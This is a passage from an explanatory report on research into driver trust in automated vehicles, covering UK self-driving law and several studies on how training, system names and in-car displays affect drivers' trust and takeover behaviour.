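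But PAVE UK also aims to enable public trust in and acceptance of self-driving technology. WMG reported that its first five public events had reached more than 10,000 people, but didn't say whether anyone's understanding had changed. In May 2026, Wayve, Nissan and Uber became PAVE UK's first members, in order "to drive public trust", according to the University of Warwick's *Wayve, Nissan and Uber join forces with PAVE UK* (2026). That is in tension with WMG's own advice about independence. However, PAVE UK says in its charter that companies must earn trust through safety, transparency and engagement with the places where the vehicles operate.

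Informed safety can also achieve different things for the public than for drivers. A driver who learns that a camera works poorly in fog can take over the steering, but a passenger in a driverless taxi or a pedestrian cannot. They can decide whether to ride in the vehicle or support its use in their town, and the overall accident rate may help them more with those decisions than an explanation of the camera.

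At a discussion that the technology company Thales hosted in London, Jennings made his remark about learning to trust self-driving cars through experience. He also called it "encouraging" that more members of the public were taking part in trials and demonstrations, and told Verdict that after a few miles a self-driving car "becomes normal". The control group's unchanged ratings in the 2018 experiment seem to be evidence against the idea that experience builds trust.

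Both observations could be true, because the control group changed vehicles and met hazards on each drive, whereas passengers in a public demonstration probably have an uneventful ride. But trust from an uneventful ride is not necessarily calibrated. If billions of miles are too few to prove that a vehicle is safe, a passenger can learn almost nothing about its rare failures from a few miles.

### What British law requires

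The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with some of the misunderstandings that Khastgir described to James. Section 78 lets the government reserve certain words for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving. Section 79 makes it an offence for a business to communicate with road users in a way likely to confuse them about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The maximum penalty under either section is two years in prison, a fine or both.

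The government chose the reserved words in July 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), from 7 January 2027 businesses may not market an unauthorised vehicle to the British public as "automated", "autonomous", "driverless" or "self-driving", or use four related phrases. They may still use such words for individual features, as in "autonomous emergency braking", if the wording doesn't suggest that the whole vehicle drives itself. "Autopilot", one of the names that WMG's 2023 report criticises as misleading, is not on the list, so any case against it would probably have to rely on the broader offence of causing confusion.

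The Department for Transport, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, said these rules were meant to reduce the risk of "confusion, misunderstanding or over-reliance" and to help build public trust. Like the Warwick group, the department wants trust to be accurate and also to increase.

In the group's terms, the marketing rules affect the internal mental model that people get from advertising, but they don't require anyone to provide static knowledge of what the system can't do. Drivers of Level 2 cars have the most use for that knowledge because they have to supervise the system. Their cars fall outside the authorisation scheme, since the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if nobody needs to monitor it.

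The rules on user information for authorised vehicles are still undecided. Each authorisation must state the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle can drive itself, and the government will have to keep a public register of authorisations. In its call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the department said it could also require companies to provide information to owners and to the "user-in-charge", the person who must be ready to take over when the vehicle signals. It asked whether these users need special training and what they should learn. The consultation closed in March 2026, and the government had not published a response by late July.

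There is no clear evidence that the Warwick trust research influenced these laws. According to WMG's 2023 report, the Law Commissions, which review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, proposed making misleading claims a criminal offence. WMG has said it will help develop the engineering requirements under the Act, but that work concerns how to make the vehicles safe rather than what to tell users.

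## Later evidence on teaching drivers what the system cannot do

Informed safety relies on drivers to remember what they learn about a car's limits and act on it. At Warwick, people drove soon after the briefing, and their only control was an emergency stop button. Other researchers have trained drivers in several ways and studied their behaviour in simulators and on real roads. Most of this work concerns Level 2 cars.

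### Listing the limits or stressing responsibility

The strongest challenge comes from *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, by DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) of the University of Toronto. They showed 61 people one of two training videos about advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), specifically adaptive cruise control and lane keeping used together. The limitation-focused video listed situations in which the system may fail, while the responsibility-focused video taught drivers that they remain responsible whatever the system does.

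*Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023), the doctoral thesis behind this work, describes the videos, each about eight minutes long. The limitation-focused video covered 20 situations in which the cruise control might not work and 21 in which the lane keeping might not. The responsibility-focused video showed only two failures, each twice, first with a driver who was looking at a phone and crashed, then with an attentive driver who took over in time.

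Participants watched 16 dashcam clips before the video, straight after it and at least four weeks later, and said what they would do if they were using the two systems. In half the clips, the driver would have needed to take over. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they knew the systems' limits or how well they judged when to step in. Straight after training, though, the limitation-focused group tended to say that the systems would fail and that they would take control, whether or not they needed to. They also trusted the systems less in situations the systems could handle.

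DeGuzman and Donmez argue that there are too many limits for drivers to learn and remember. In interviews, 15 people in the limitation-focused group complained about how many there were. Two of the 15, who had never used the systems, said they wouldn't use them at all, an example of accurate information causing disuse.

Some of the results are more favorable to informed safety. After watching either video, people trusted the systems less in the clips where the systems would have struggled, and their trust was still lower weeks later. Those who had never used the systems also became better at judging when to take over. The Warwick experiment had not shown that a briefing could lower trust where it should be low. But everyone in the Toronto study saw one of the videos, so the improvement could have come partly from thinking about the same clips several times.

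The interviews also suggest that calibrating trust may encourage misuse. Two people in the limitation-focused group said that knowing where the systems would fail made them more comfortable doing something else where the systems should work. Their trust had become more specific, as calibration requires, but they planned to use it as a reason to stop supervising, which is misuse in a Level 2 car.

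*Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024) examines drivers' behaviour rather than their intentions. Its 47 participants watched one of the two kinds of video or none, then drove a simulated Level 2 car with a monitor that alerted them when they looked away from the road for too long. The car had to slow down to avoid a collision in eight events, and in some of these the driver had to act. DeGuzman and Donmez found that when there was no visible sign of trouble ahead, the responsibility-focused group took fewer long glances (three seconds or more) at a distracting task than the other two groups. The limitation-focused group took over more slowly than both other groups.

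In the thesis, which reports the same experiment with 40 participants, the responsibility-focused group also took over sooner than the untrained group. The published abstract does not include this result, so the evidence for better attention is stronger than the evidence for faster reactions. The responsibility-focused video also had moving scenes where the other had still pictures, and DeGuzman accepts that it may simply have held people's attention better.

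In the thesis analysis, the three groups did not differ significantly in trust ratings, knowledge or how often they took over. The Warwick group expects knowledge to improve behaviour by adjusting trust. In this study, people watched the road better without any measurable change in knowledge or trust, although a modest change could easily go undetected in groups of 13 or 14.

Teaching limits has worked better elsewhere. DeGuzman cites a 2022 study by Carney, Gaspar and Horrey of adaptive cruise control, which leaves the steering to the driver. In a simulator, people who had received training based on an owner's manual took back control fastest, followed by owners with six months' experience and then untrained people. But in a 2018 test-track study by Victor and others, 30% of drivers in a car that steered and controlled its own speed hit a stationary inflatable vehicle in their path, despite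 classroom training on the system's limits and reminders to watch the road. Many of them said afterwards that they had trusted or expected the car to deal with it.

### Explaining how the system works

The Warwick group could reply that it proposed explaining how the system works, not listing 41 situations.

The Toronto experiments don't settle this, because both videos opened with the same brief explanation of how the systems use cameras and sensors, how far ahead the cruise control can detect vehicles and where the lane keeping looks for road markings. The researchers compared two additions to that explanation, so they never tested an explanation against a list.

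The interviews suggest that the explanation had some effect. Among people whose interest in the systems hadn't changed, 14 in the responsibility-focused group mentioned learning more about the limits of the sensors, compared with one in the limitation-focused group. Seven people in the responsibility-focused group said those limits were why they planned to do fewer distracting things at the wheel. Perhaps people remember a short explanation better when it isn't followed by 41 examples.

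Boelhouwer and colleagues tested explanation more directly in 2019, with drivers who had no experience of assistance systems. According to DeGuzman, those who learned how the sensors work and how far they reach were no better at deciding when to take over than those who learned nothing about the system. Boelhouwer and colleagues thought the drivers had trouble remembering the information and applying it as traffic changed. The result counts against Jennings and colleagues' use of Rasmussen, at least for decisions made at the wheel.

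A more recent Japanese simulator experiment was based on Rasmussen's distinction between rules and knowledge. Fifty-five drivers new to Level 2 cars each heard one of three briefings lasting about five minutes. Fifteen learned how the cameras detect the surroundings and why bad weather makes the images worse. Twenty heard about much the same weather problems, but as boundaries at which they should be ready to take over. The other 20 heard only minimal instructions. After 15 minutes of automated driving, the vehicle in front braked hard and the car signalled the driver to take control. Drivers who had heard the explanation reacted faster than those who had heard about boundaries, but no faster than those given minimal instructions.

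Trust rose in all three Japanese groups, and the briefing made no significant difference to the rise. Average trust in each group rose by 1 to 6 points out of 100 after the briefing, and by another 8 to 13 after a short practice drive. This strengthens the suspicion that part of the rise at Warwick came from experience.

Kraus and colleagues' 2019 experiments provide the best support for explaining a system's limits to drivers, although they concern highly automated driving, in which people could play a game on a tablet. In the second experiment, with 47 participants, some people were told beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop safely. This did not significantly lower their trust before the drive. When a malfunction occurred, average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among people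 who had not been given the explanation, but only from 5.75 to 5.67 among those who had.

People in the second group had also experienced a malfunction during practice, so the explanation may not be the only reason their trust stayed steady. Each of these two groups also had only 11 or 12 members. The second group's steady trust was reasonable because the car handled its own failure, but a Level 2 driver who stays equally calm after a malfunction may be making a mistake.

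### The same facts with a different emphasis

A system's name and the tone of its advertising can also work against a briefing. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes an American road study of 90 people who had never driven a Level 2 car. The researchers removed or covered the branding on a Cadillac with the Super Cruise system. Half the participants learned about "AutonoDrive", in materials that stressed capability and convenience, and half about "DriveAssist", in materials that stressed limitations and the driver's responsibility. Both versions were accurate and contained all the important safety information.

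Participants then drove about 31 miles on a motorway-style road. The AutonoDrive group spent more time than the DriveAssist group with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. When the system unexpectedly switched itself off, they were also more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond. After driving, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name had made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group (Butcher, 2020, *Report highlights risk of complacency with ADAS*).

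What drivers learn before setting off can therefore affect how they behave on a real road. But telling them truthfully about a limit may not be enough. All the materials said that the system could not detect vehicles to its sides, yet the AutonoDrive group was still more likely to believe that it could. Almost everybody understood that they had to pay attention, so the groups differed in how much they thought the car would do for them.

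The study had no group with neutral materials, so it is unclear whether the cautious version reduced people's confidence or the upbeat one inflated it. The cautious version also covered both the system's limitations and the driver's responsibility, so the result doesn't show which kind of training works better. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety researchers found that many of the differences between the groups persisted after one drive with the real system, and some increased.

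### Knowing more without deciding better

Results from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's newest experiments are less favourable to informed safety. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding* (2025) describes two experiments, each with 60 people, on lane keeping, adaptive cruise control and a Level 2 system that combined speed control with lane centring.

In the first experiment, everyone learned what the systems do, how to switch them on and off and where they fail. One group received only this training, a second also answered questions and received feedback, and a third also learned about risks that come from the driver, including distraction and trusting the technology to do things it can't. In the second experiment, people trained either by video or in a real car, and either watched a demonstration or practised. All 120 participants then drove in a simulator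 and faced situations the systems were not designed to handle reliably.

Knowledge improved with every kind of training. Feedback produced the largest gains in the first experiment, and in the second, people learned more in the car than from a video. But the researchers found no evidence that any kind of training significantly improved decisions about switching the systems off where they wouldn't work reliably. Some groups responded faster or steered better in particular comparisons, but there was no consistent pattern.

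The experiments are a problem for informed safety because drivers gained accurate knowledge but showed no sign of using it for the decision it was meant to improve. However, everyone had some training before the simulator drive, so the experiments compare one kind of training with another and can't show that training is useless. With typically 15 to 20 people per group, they could also have missed a moderate effect.

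These results also weaken the case for responsibility-focused training, since extra teaching about the driver's role did not improve decisions. They are consistent with the Toronto experiment, where training changed how people watched the road but barely changed the number of takeovers. It may be easier to persuade drivers to pay attention than to teach them which situations call for manual control.

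Training in what to do may also suit drivers of cars above Level 2. The RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020) describes a University of Nottingham simulator study of Level 3 automation, in which the driver may stop watching the road but has to take over when asked. Drivers given behavioural training, which included a checklist, acted in a more measured way and better understood what the car could and couldn't do.

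### Training that drivers will use

None of this helps drivers who never take the training. DeGuzman cites surveys in which people most often learned about assistance systems by trial and error or by reading the owner's manual, so the Warwick group's view that people don't read manuals is too sweeping. But drivers learn little about rare failures by trial and error. In the Toronto study, 25 people had used such systems in the weeks between the two sessions, and only three had encountered a limitation.

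The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) looks at what would make people choose to learn about these systems. In focus groups, owners of cars with partial automation said they had learned mainly by trial and error. They wanted self-paced training that explained more clearly how the technology works, which is close to what the Warwick group has in mind. They rejected in-person demonstrations, such as those by dealership staff.

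The researchers then asked people to drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E along a 107-mile route and use its partial automation. They offered training but did not tell anyone to use it. Half the participants could watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive messages at set points along the route. Everyone also had a flip-book on the passenger seat. More than 80% of those offered the interactive messages completed most or all of them, and people were significantly more likely to report using the messages than the video or the flip-book.

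This is the best evidence that a briefing could reach drivers outside a laboratory, but the researchers did not test whether the messages improved anyone's driving. They also chose a route with light traffic and started each message where the road was straight and nobody was merging, whereas a manufacturer would have to make the training safe on any road.

### Information during the drive

Messages inside the car begin to make the distinction between static and real-time knowledge less clear. The Warwick group had left real-time knowledge for later work.

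A display can remind drivers of their own role as well as report on the car. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users’ Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, tested such reminders on 37 employees of BASt, Germany's federal road research institute. The participants, none of whom worked in its automotive engineering division, watched videos of dashboard displays for systems from Level 1 to Level 4. Nineteen saw descriptive system names, such as "Assisted Mode", most with a short reminder, such as "Please supervise and correct". The other 18 saw names in the style of existing products, such as "Premium Cruise", and no reminders.

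People given the descriptive names and reminders answered 73% of questions about their role correctly, against 50% in the other group. The advantage seemed largest for a Level 2 system that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The groups did not differ significantly on which activities, such as watching a film, a driver may do while the system is on. Even the better-informed group answered only 53% of those questions correctly. Czupi and Shi changed names and reminders together, so they can't tell which helped. They collected the answers on a computer in March 2023, in preparation for a study on the road, so they tested understanding rather than driving.

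DeGuzman cites several experiments in which live information did change driving. Drivers took over faster when a display showed how reliable the automation was or how close it was to its operating limits. In a 2021 study by He, Kanaan and Donmez, drivers kept a larger gap to the vehicle in front when the display combined the surrounding traffic, the automation's capability and a request to take over. A display without the traffic information was less effective. These results suggest that live information may be more useful than a prior briefing in the seconds before a hazard, when Boelhouwer and colleagues' participants seemed unable to apply what they had learned.

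At Warwick, Arun Ulahannan studied what drivers of Level 2 cars want to know and what they look at. Jennings and Birrell were two of the four academic supervisors of this engineering doctorate, and Jaguar Land Rover supported it financially. Ulahannan (2019), in *Information Requirements for Future HMI in Partially Automated Vehicles*, first interviewed 25 people about a ten-minute simulated drive. (HMI stands for human-machine interface, here mainly the car's displays.) Some wanted a lot of information and others very little, apparently because they had different expectations of what the car could do. This matters for informed safety because a driver who overestimates the car may also see the least need for information about it. In a public discussion about trust in automated vehicles at Coventry Transport Museum, the 35 participants also considered the information inside the car important.

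Ulahannan then listed nine types of information with the help of Jaguar Land Rover's experts, and used eye tracking in two simulator studies to see which ones drivers looked at. The studies had 17 and 27 participants, who returned over three or five days. The first covered uneventful driving, and the second added warnings and handovers of control.

Participants consistently used explanations of what the vehicle was doing and why more than any other type of information. Ulahannan had not found such explanations on any existing Level 2 display. They closely resemble what the Warwick group calls real-time knowledge, and their popularity supports the view that people want reasons as well as status lights.

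As people became familiar with the car, they looked more at information confirming that it was working properly at that moment and less at information that could help them predict what it would do next. A single-session test, like the 2018 experiment, would miss this change. The change also complicates the group's definition of informed safety, which includes telling drivers what the system intends to do. Experienced drivers may look at that information less because they can already predict the car or because they have stopped checking, and eye tracking alone can't show which.
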